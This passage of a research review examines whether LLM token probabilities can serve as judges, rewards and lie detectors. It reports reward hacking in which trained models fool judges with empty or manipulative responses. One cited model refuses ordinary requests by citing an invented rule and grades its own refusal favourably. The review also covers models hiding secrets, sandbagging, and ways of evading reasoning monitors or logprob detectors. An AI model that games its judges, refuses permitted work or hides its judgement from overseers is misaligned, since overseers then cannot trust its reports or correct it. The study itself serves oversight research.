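The expected score did best for the top three judges, partly because written scores often tie. In a separate sample, Llama gave both responses the same score out of 10 in 27% of pairs. Girrbach and colleagues broke such ties at random.

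Prometheus was trained to grade in its own format and did not respond to the other prompts as asked, so its token probabilities were useless, but a probe on the same model still worked. Girrbach and colleagues blame poorly calibrated logits for Qwen3 14B's low expected-score result. The model may instead have been about to write something other than a number, as Villuri and colleagues often found when they asked smaller Qwen3 models for a one-character verdict.

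P(yes) was good at choosing between two responses but poor at matching ratings on a scale. For Phi-4, its average Pearson correlation with ratings by people or GPT-4 was 0.52, compared with 0.59 for both the written score and the expected score. Pearson correlation is highest when scores rise in a straight line with the ratings, and most P(yes) values were close to 0 or 1. Using log-odds instead of P(yes) might narrow the gap.

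### Which conditions predict the winner?

The table brings the comparisons together. "Direct" means that the judge gave its verdict or score without reasoning first.

| Study | Task | Judge | Output format | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Checking claims, three public benchmarks | GPT-4.1-mini | Analysis and verdict in JSON | VERDI |
| Qi and colleagues | Four of Indeed's own checks | GPT-4.1-mini | Analysis and verdict in JSON | VERDI on two, token probability on one, stated confidence on one |
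| Radharapu and colleagues | Comparing two responses | Seven judges | Reasoning, then a verdict or scores | Probe over stated confidence for six judges |
| Gulati and Wunder | Checking own maths solutions, familiar benchmark | Three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters | Direct yes or no | Probe at 5% review |
| Gulati and Wunder | Checking own maths solutions, new benchmark | The same three models | Direct yes or no | P(yes) over the probe in five of six tests |
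| Thelwall and Yang | Rating research articles | GPT-4o-mini | Direct star rating | Expected score |
| Girrbach and colleagues | Scoring single responses to find the better one | Five judges | Direct score or yes/no | Expected score or probe, depending on the judge |

The best sign that token probabilities will do badly is that the judge reasons before giving its verdict. The most direct evidence comes from Chegini and colleagues, who tested the same judges with and without reasoning. However, token probabilities still beat stated confidence on three of Indeed's checks even when the judge wrote an analysis first. When the judge answers directly and keeps to the format, P(yes) or the expected score is a good default that needs no labels.

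A probe has an advantage when labels from the same task are available, particularly if the overseer can review only a few cases. The labels also give it an advantage unrelated to its access to activations. Rescaling P(yes) with labels would not change how it ranks cases, so a fairer comparison would combine P(yes) with other measures that don't require activations, such as the solution's length and the probability the model gave its own answer. Gulati and Wunder recommend training the same classifier on such measures, which would show how much of the probe's lead comes from the model's internals.

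## Can a model whose work is judged exploit the judge's readout?

When one model judges another, the evaluated model controls only the text that the judge reads, unlike a model whose own probabilities an overseer reads. But the judge computes its logits from that text. If the judge writes whichever verdict word is more probable, it accepts the work exactly when its log-odds of "yes" are above zero. A rewrite that raises the log-odds from −1 to 1 turns a "no" into a "yes" and also raises P(yes) from 0.27 to 0.73. Any text that gets a "yes" from this judge also puts P(yes) above one half, so reading the probability gives no protection by itself.

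The judge's probability can still show doubt that is missing from its written verdict. If a wrong solution gets a P(yes) of 0.60 and sound ones usually get 0.95, the judge's written verdicts accept them all, but an overseer with a cutoff of 0.90 would reject the wrong one. To get its work accepted, the evaluated model would then have to raise the judge's log-odds of "yes" to 2.2 instead of 0. The higher cutoff also rejects some sound work that the judge doubts, and it helps only as long as the judge is less certain about persuasive wrong answers than about right ones.

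Text can sway a judge even when nobody has optimised it to persuade. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models judge answers with and without the reasoning behind them. The judges gave a written verdict of correct or incorrect without reasoning themselves. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions, of which 23.2% were right. The paper gives errors as shares of all answers, but the table gives wrong answers judged correct as a share of wrong answers, and right answers judged incorrect as a share of right answers.

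| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weaker judges accepted many more wrong answers once they saw the reasoning. The stronger judges used it to find errors, but they also rejected more right answers. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable writer than Qwen3-8B, every judge accepted more answers than it did without the reasoning.

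How well the reasoning flowed also affected judges' verdicts. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning without changing the answers, which cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4%.

### What a graded reward pays for

A model is more likely to exploit a judge when developers use that judge to train it, because training reinforces whatever the judge scores highly. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

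*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) defines two rewards for a judge that writes 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The binary reward is the digit the judge writes. The soft reward is the probability of 1 if the judge writes 1, and one minus the probability of 0 if it writes 0. If the probabilities of the two digits sum to one, the soft reward equals P(yes) whichever digit the judge writes.

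Most of the experiments below train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several answers to each problem, and the method compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes eight wrong answers to a problem. The judge gives seven of them a P(yes) of 0.10 and the eighth, which is equally wrong but more fluent, 0.20. If the reward is the judge's written verdict, and the judge always writes its more probable word, it rejects all eight and the model learns nothing from them. If the reward is P(yes), the fluent answer has an advantage of about 2.5, the largest value possible in a group of eight. Because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, it is as large as if the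 judge had accepted the fluent answer with certainty and rejected the rest.

Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the group's standard deviation. The fluent answer's advantage is then 0.20 − 0.1125, or about 0.09, compared with 0.875 for a single accepted answer among eight.

A written verdict can also reward small gains in P(yes). If the judge samples its verdict at a temperature of 1, it accepts the fluent answer 20% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Over many groups, the average reward equals P(yes), so a sampled verdict rewards the same gain with more noise. The gain goes unrewarded only if the judge always writes its more probable word, which here is "no" for every answer.

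Graded rewards also have an advantage over binary ones. Suppose the judge accepts all eight answers but gives the four right ones a P(yes) of 0.95 and the four wrong ones 0.60. A binary reward treats all eight alike, while rewarding P(yes) pushes the model towards the right ones. Whether a graded reward helps therefore depends on whether the judge still gives correct answers a higher P(yes) after training has changed how the model writes.

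### Training against P(yes)

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested a graded reward of this kind on grade-school mathematics. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and did not reason. The reward was the judge's P(yes) after Platt scaling, fitted to labelled answers from before training. Wang trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in twelve model-judge combinations.

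The table shows five judges that trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which started at 33% accuracy on 200 held-out problems. The AUROC measures how well each judge separates right answers from wrong ones. The last column gives the rise in the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

| Judge | AUROC before training | Answers accepted, before → after 150 steps | Accuracy after 150 steps | Rise in wrong answers accepted |
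|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% | 0.37 |

Average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 percentage points at any check in any of the twelve combinations. As a control, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger model then gained 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards caused its earlier failure to improve. The smaller model made no clear gain even with the answer key, but its accuracy did not collapse, ending at 32%.

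Most of the accepted wrong answers were fluent solutions with a faulty set-up or an arithmetic error. In one, the larger model's only mistake was in the final addition, and the 7-billion-parameter judge gave the solution a calibrated score of 0.82, high enough that an overseer would have had little reason to suspect an error.

Wang also examined what determines how fast and how far this goes. Two comparisons that Wang specified in advance went against the hypothesis that it happens more slowly when the judge is further ahead of the trained model in ability. In one, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the 0.5-billion-parameter model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the 1.5-billion-parameter one, but the rise in accepted wrong answers reached half its possible size after about 26 steps with the smaller judge and 90 with the larger.

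The amount of hacking depended more clearly on the judge. Judges with a higher initial AUROC tended to show a smaller rise in accepted wrong answers (rank correlation −0.69). But twelve combinations are too few to separate the effect of the judge's own skill from that of its lead over the model. Wang also didn't include a binary reward for comparison, so the results don't show how much of the hacking came from using a graded one.

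### Written verdicts fail as rewards too

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known failure of a written verdict, discovered by accident while training a model with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge compared each response with a reference answer and wrote YES or NO, which became a reward of 1 or 0. Training collapsed, and responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to write a stock opening phrase with no solution after it, which the judge often accepted.

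The researchers then tested ten such empty responses, including single punctuation marks, on other judges and five sets of questions. Averaged over all the responses and question sets, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%, Llama-3-70B 80.6%, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%. Larger models were not necessarily safer, since Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 12.6%.

A model can learn to exploit these false acceptances without gradually becoming more persuasive. Once it happens to produce a response that the judge accepts, a binary reward reinforces that response with the full reward. Probabilities could have revealed the problem only if the judges had assigned a lower probability of being correct to the empty responses than to real solutions, which Zhao and colleagues did not measure.

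Retraining the judge worked. The researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments NO and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average, and agreed with people on normal answers about as well as a judge trained without the fragments. Removing the question from the prompt also helped in mathematics, where the judge can check the response against the reference answer alone. This cut Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions.

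### Which weakness training finds first

A judge may accept many kinds of bad response, but training can reinforce only those that the model happens to write. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction. For each kind of response they calculated its exposure, the expected number of rewarded examples per training step:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses of this kind × chance that the judge accepts one

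All seven judges gave written verdicts, some after reasoning, and the reward was 1 or 0. In one run with 256 responses per step, the model wrote one kind of empty claim 2.16% of the time, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. This gives an exposure, or expected number of accepted responses per step, of 3.4. The model wrote a second kind 0.39% of the time, and the judge accepted it 90% of the time, for an exposure of 0.9. The model exploited the more common kind first, at step 50. It exploited the second kind at step 70, and that kind was dominant by the end of the run.

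The model exploited the judge's readout in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of response it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. In six further runs with only two kinds of bad response planted, the predictions recorded in advance were all correct.

These results are more about which weakness a model learns to exploit than about whether it learns to exploit one. The unmodified model almost never wrote such responses (19 in 174,760), so Lyu and colleagues introduced them by fine-tuning before reinforcement learning began. Without this fine-tuning, 300 steps of reinforcement learning produced no exploitation. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where the judge rejects most honest attempts, so a single accepted fake gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on easy problems.

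A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether it could be exploited. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. When each was used as the reward for training on hard problems, the trained model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original in one. Before using a judge as a reward, overseers should therefore sample responses from the model they plan to train and measure how often the judge accepts the bad ones.

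If P(yes) were the reward, the acceptance rate in the formula would no longer be enough to detect an exploit. Suppose honest but failed attempts at a hard problem get a P(yes) of 0.05 and an empty response gets 0.30. The empty response then has a positive advantage, even though a judge that writes its more probable word would reject it every time. An audit for a graded reward should therefore compare average probabilities as well as count acceptances.

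### Do reasoning judges make better rewards?

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave the score directly and others reasoned first. They then trained three models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. For both kinds of judge, the reward was the expected score from the judge's token probabilities.

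Every model trained against a direct judge ended up reward hacking severely. Most got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the hacking but did not prevent it.

Models trained against reasoning judges also kept improving by gpt-oss-120b's scores. But in all of the more than 100 examples the researchers inspected, the Llama-3.1-8B model refused an ordinary request, cited an invented rule that forbade it, and assessed its own refusal favourably. gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect this trick after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target it. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, the Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

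Training with the reasoning judge had taught a small model to fool much stronger judges. An overseer who checked the results only with another language model would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

Liu and colleagues also tested judges that compared two responses and wrote which was better. A response's reward was the share of the seven other responses in its group that it beat. The direct judge again led to severe hacking, and the reasoning judge again led to high scores earned through manipulative text. The difference between direct and reasoning judges therefore does not depend on reading token probabilities. However, a share of seven comparisons is graded, so this reward is not a clean example of a binary one.

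Some of the reasoning judges' advantage may come from resembling the evaluator, gpt-oss-120b. They had learned from its written reasoning, and without that training stage, models hacked them much as they had hacked the direct judges. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test did not predict which judges would be hacked. The direct judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with it slightly more than the reasoning judge with 4 billion did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect), but the scores of the direct judge's models fell.

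*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a different ranking for judges with 4 billion parameters. It rates the models trained with these judges by Elo, which is computed from paired comparisons. When the judges had been trained for the task, the model trained with a judge that only answered peaked at 961. The model trained with a judge that reasoned peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. With untrained judges, reasoning gave the higher peak.

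Reasoning did not reliably stop judges from accepting empty responses either. When Zhao and colleagues had judges reason and take a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on one set of mixed questions, but Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on grade-school mathematics.

### Two probability readouts as rewards

Most of these studies change the judge along with the readout. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, came closer to isolating the readout by building two rewards on the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. One reward was the ordinary probability of the option letter for "correct". The other came from a decision model, which adds a trained component that turns the last internal activations into probabilities for the listed options. The authors work at FuturixAI, which built the decision model.

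Neither reward used a reference answer or written reasoning. For both, the researchers averaged over the two option orders and applied Platt scaling fitted to the same 1,024 labelled answers. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics for 100 steps. The table shows the rewards' calibration error and AUROC on the 25,600 answers that the model wrote during each run.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 after training | Calibration error | AUROC |
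|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | | |
| Random | 72.8% | | |
| Option-letter probability | 75.5% | 0.141 | 0.943 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 0.074 | 0.956 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | | |

The decision model gave more accurate probabilities, but it is unclear whether using it as the reward produced a better model. The difference of 1.3 points has a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1, and each reward had only one training run. The comparison also tests more than the readout, because FuturixAI's training had changed the model's internal activations too. A new readout fitted to the original model's activations still did worse than the decision model on three of four benchmarks.

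Neither reward showed signs of hacking, in contrast to Wang's results with a similar readout. The average reward stayed below the trained model's true accuracy throughout, by 0.04 to 0.06 for the decision model and 0.09 to 0.13 for the option letters. The contrast with Wang's results could be due to the larger judge, which was more than three times the size of Wang's largest, the decision to stop training after 100 steps, or the small penalty that kept the trained model close to its starting point.

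Agnihotri and Kapoor also did not divide advantages by the standard deviation. In 57% of the groups, the eight answers were all right or all wrong, so differences in reward within those groups could not reflect whether the final answer was correct. Without the division, small differences in reward within those groups had little effect on training.

The decision model was less reliable on hard problems. In a separate run on problems that the answering model mostly failed, the decision model gave "correct" an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems, so a longer run on such problems would be a stricter test. To measure the effect of a graded reward directly, researchers would need to add a run in which the reward is the same judge's more probable word, and score all the trained models with the answer key.

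## Can a model keep its judgement out of its own token probabilities?

When an overseer asks a model about its own conduct and reads P(yes), the model being judged computes that probability. One might still trust it because training may have taught the model to write misleading words, but nobody has taught it to produce misleading logits. This argument can mean that models do not normally shape these probabilities to mislead, that they cannot, or that they could not learn to. Tests of current models mostly address whether they normally do. Whether they can depends on how they compute the probabilities, and whether they could learn to do so depends on what training can change.

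### One distribution for the word and the number

Suppose a model has read an answer key it was told not to read, and an overseer asks, "Did you read the answer key?" If the model answers only "yes" or "no" and the software samples at temperature 1, the chance of a written "yes" is exactly the P(yes) that the overseer reads. A model that almost always denies the act must therefore have a P(yes) near zero, even if it has no information that the overseer reads this probability.

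At a temperature near zero, even a P(yes) of 0.49 produces a denial every time, so more doubt can lie behind the same word. How much remains depends partly on training. If developers fine-tune a model on written denials, the loss on each one is −ln(1 − p), where p is P(yes). Its slope with respect to the log-odds L is:

d[−ln(1 − p)]/dL = p

Training on denials lowers the log-odds of "yes" 80 times as fast where P(yes) is 0.08 as where it is 0.001, if each case is treated separately. It therefore tends to narrow the gap in log-odds between cases where the model broke the rule and cases where it did not.

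Token probabilities can distinguish denials that look the same in text. For example, one model might deny something with a P(yes) of 0.001 and another with a P(yes) of 0.08. Their log-odds are −6.9 and −2.4. Repeated sampling would also tell them apart. In 100 samples at a temperature of 1, the second model would answer "yes" about eight times, and the first would usually never answer "yes".

### When a small probability is evidence

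A P(yes) of 0.08 means little unless the overseer knows what values the same model gives when it is innocent. If P(yes) stays between 0.0005 and 0.002 in runs where, according to the logs, the agent never opened the key, then 0.08 is far outside the normal range and worth investigating. If P(yes) ranges from 0.001 to 0.15 in those runs, 0.08 is within the normal range and gives little reason for suspicion.

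The reading could also come from a general bias towards answering "yes", which control questions like those in *Latent Introspection* can reveal. These questions ask about things the agent certainly did not do, so only the difference between their log-odds and the reading is specific to the answer key. If P(yes) averages about 0.06 on the control questions, their log-odds are −2.75 and the reading is only 0.3 higher. If P(yes) averages 0.001, the reading is 4.5 higher.

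When the overseer asks "Did you lie?", P(yes) may also rise after an honest mistake, because the model can now detect its error. The comparison cases should therefore include honest mistakes.

### Signs of lying in unrelated answers

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues showed in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) that the probabilities of the words a model doesn't write can contain information missing from its written answer. They instructed GPT-3.5 to lie about facts it stated correctly under ordinary prompts. When they asked "Did you just lie?", it never admitted lying.

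Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore asked 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie, resetting the conversation before each one. Some questions were about lying in general, some were about simple facts, and some had no right answer, such as a request to pick "yes" or "no" at random. They then used logistic regression to combine the answers into one score. They fitted one version to the written answers and another to the difference between the logprobs of "yes" and "no". The table shows the AUROC in four tests that differed from the training examples.

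| Test | Questions about lying, written | Questions about lying, logprobs | No right answer, written | No right answer, logprobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about one topic only | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Role-play with an incentive to lie | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Models fine-tuned to lie | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

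Across all ten tests and three kinds of question, logprobs did better in 19 of 30 comparisons, tied in 8 and did worse in 3.

The detector's score followed how likely the model was to lie in its next replies, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.96. It did not simply respond to false statements, since it stayed low when the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answer with a wrong one. The detector can therefore flag a model that has been told to lie but has not yet lied, and miss one that lied earlier and was then told to be truthful. Some tests also needed a different cutoff.

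### Models that verifiably know the truth

A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky isn't green. Cooney surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A detector may therefore fail on such a model because the detector is poor or because the model isn't lying.

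To settle this, Cooney trained 13 new versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some treated the user as a woman, or as a man, but denied having any information about the user's gender. Others deliberately made mistakes on mathematics questions in English, invented citations about AI safety, or had some other hidden habit. All of them stated the secret in their reasoning and denied it in their replies. Cooney discarded responses whose reasoning gave no clear sign of the secret.

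Because the reasoning could be a trained habit, Cooney also set new tasks that drew on the secret without asking about it. One was to translate into French a sentence whose verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. Among the models with a gender secret, Qwen 3.5 acted on it in 60% of these tasks and Qwen 3.6 in 78%. The models that underperformed in mathematics reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. This is stronger evidence of belief than there was for earlier test models, though it is not proof.

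Cooney compared four detectors. The first was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the conversation, including the reasoning. The second and third were probes that read the model's activations, one during the suspected lie and the other at the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?" The fourth was Pacchiardi and colleagues' method, which used logprobs on 50 unrelated questions. The table shows median results for the probes and the logprob method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.50.

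| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the suspected lie | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the follow-up answer | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Logprobs on unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

GPT-5.5 Pro did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Part of its lead comes from the study's design, because Cooney kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the secret.

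The fall in balanced accuracy overstates how much information was lost. Cooney set the cutoffs so that each probe and the logprob classifier flagged 1% of ordinary replies. The first probe still usually ranked lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but the cutoff no longer separated them. The starting figure for logprobs is also uncertain, because Cooney's results for individual models give 0.76 and 0.80 for the two original Qwen models, not 0.85.

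Cooney also gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 the gender secret in its prompt, without any fine-tuning, and the logprob classifier did about as badly as it had on the fine-tuned models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.51 and an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70. This is evidence against the idea that training taught the models to keep the lie out of their probabilities. The classifier probably did badly because its unrelated questions seem to detect a general tendency to lie, which a model with one secret doesn't have. The probe on the follow-up answer, however, worked well on the prompted secret (AUROC 0.90 to 0.93), so fine-tuning probably did cause the probe's decline.

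None of the four detectors used P(yes) on the question "did you lie?" itself. The experiment therefore shows that one indirect use of token probabilities fails on these secrets, but it does not show how much reading P(yes) directly would reveal.

Cooney also tested prompted lies across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general capability index. Greater capability therefore did not by itself help these models hide a lie. Logprobs were most useful when the judge had no reasoning to read. On four Gemma and Llama models without a reasoning mode, the judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 0.52 to 0.60, while the logprob classifier scored 0.77 to 0.84. Cooney did not train any model to evade a detector, and studied the effect of scale only on prompted lies.

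### False confessions

A model with no hidden goal can also answer "yes" when asked directly whether it has one. Cooney put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and training to the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B. The paper reports four false confessions but lists five, including one to having a goal that the model is not meant to disclose. The model answered "yes" to "Do you have a hidden objective?" but "no" to "Do you have a secret objective?"

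On 11 questions about deliberate underperformance, Llama 3.3 70B confessed falsely on three and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on six. Gemma 3 27B and two gpt-oss models confessed on none. On 160 questions about the four habits Cooney adapted from an earlier set of test models, Llama 3.3 70B confessed on 31, although nobody had trained it to have any of those habits. The two ordinary Qwen models confessed on one and four.

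A model with a real secret can claim to have a different, false one. A version of Llama trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored denied this training, but said it had a secret objective to take over the world.

Cooney reports these written answers but not the probabilities behind them. The answers still help in interpreting P(yes), because a model that writes "yes" to a fifth of such questions when innocent will probably give many more of them a P(yes) of 0.08. That value would be more noteworthy from one of the Qwen models, which rarely confess falsely.

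### Asking whether the answer was true

Training or instructing a model to give a false answer may not change how it assesses that answer later. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3 models trained by their developer to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models classified their own responses as true or false almost as well as an uncensored model did. These lies arose in ordinary commercial training, so they are closer to what an overseer might meet than lies created by researchers.

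Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected cases in which a model under pressure contradicted what it had said when asked neutrally. They then asked the model whether it had lied. With simple prompts, Qwen3-235B separated its lies from its honest answers with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, and smaller models were near chance.

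The models did better when asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" This suggests that they were mostly judging the transcript as an outsider would, without special access to what had caused the answer. An overseer could ask the third-person question in a new conversation, where a habit of self-defence has less influence. However, the labels are uncertain, since a check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them.

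*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) compared a token probability with a stated one. Two models, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, answered questions that gave them a reason to mislead but no instruction to do so. In the same reply, each model estimated how likely its answer was to be correct. The researchers then showed the model its answer in a new conversation and measured P(True), the probability that it would label the answer true.

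A low stated estimate identified deceptive answers with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.88 across two benchmarks. P(True) did almost as well in one of the four comparisons (0.856 against 0.864) and worse in the other three. But the difference may be due more to context than to the readout, because each model gave its stated estimate in the same reply as its reasoning, while P(True) came from a conversation that contained only the question and the answer. In a new conversation, the models' stated estimates were still lower for deceptive answers, averaging between 0.16 and 0.56, than for the others, which averaged between 0.77 and 0.81.

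These results support the claim that models do not normally hide their assessment of a false answer if the overseer asks about it in a way that training has not covered. They are weaker evidence about P(yes), because much of the information came from written answers and stated estimates.

### Can a model set its own probabilities?

A model can in principle keep its judgement out of its token probabilities, because no barrier separates its logits from its other computations. The same network that represents whether an answer is true also computes the logit for "yes", so it could lower that logit in response to anything it represents, without first inspecting the logit's value.

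In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) studied a related limit by searching for prompts that made a model produce a chosen next-token distribution. Distributions with very low or very high entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread, were easier to produce than those in between. A split between "yes" and "no" has an entropy of at most ln 2, or 0.69, compared with 10.8 for an even spread over 50,000 tokens. Every yes-or-no split is therefore near the low end, and the result gives no reason to think any of them is impossible to produce. But the researchers optimised the prompts from outside the model, which is different from a model adjusting its own probabilities on request.

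The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) included tasks that came closer to testing deliberate control. The model had to assign specified probabilities to its next word, which it cannot do by imitating ordinary text.

Training can improve this ability considerably. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to produce random numbers from a distribution described in the prompt. One of their methods sets a target probability for every permitted next token and penalises the model for missing it. With two possible tokens, a target of q and a model probability of p, the penalty is:

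q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

This is zero only when p = q. The method took just 189 training steps. On kinds of distribution not seen in training, including a choice between two outcomes with a stated probability, the error in the sampled numbers typically fell to between a quarter and a half of its earlier size, and the mismatch in the token probabilities fell roughly tenfold. Some models became worse at arithmetic.

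Baldelli and colleagues trained models to produce random numbers, but their penalty works for any pair of tokens. A developer could set q to 0.001 for every question about lying, whether or not the model had lied, and train away much of the remaining probability that an overseer hopes to read. The claim that a model "could not learn to" do this is therefore the least defensible of the three. It is less clear whether a model would learn this when nobody sets a target for its probabilities, though training on denials already pushes in the same direction.

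Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models stated average probabilities of 0.84 and 0.87 that their false answers were correct. For one of the two, neither the stated probability nor the average token probability of the reply separated false answers from true ones better than chance. An overseer could not tell from these measurements whether training had changed what the model treats as true or only what it reports.

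### Control over written reasoning

An overseer who doubts a model's denial can mainly turn to its written reasoning instead, but models are gaining control over that too. The news site Forkast, covering OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reports that a measure of how well a model can control its reasoning text rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that training can lead models to evade an overseer's readout, and OpenAI found that Astra can, when instructed, evade monitors that read its reasoning.

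The percentages for reasoning measure whether a model can control its text on request, while Baldelli and colleagues' results measure how closely a fine-tuned model matches a requested distribution, so the two cannot be compared. To get comparable results, researchers could tell the same model a secret and instruct it to keep the secret out of its reasoning in one test and out of its P(yes) in another, then measure how well an overseer detects the secret in each.
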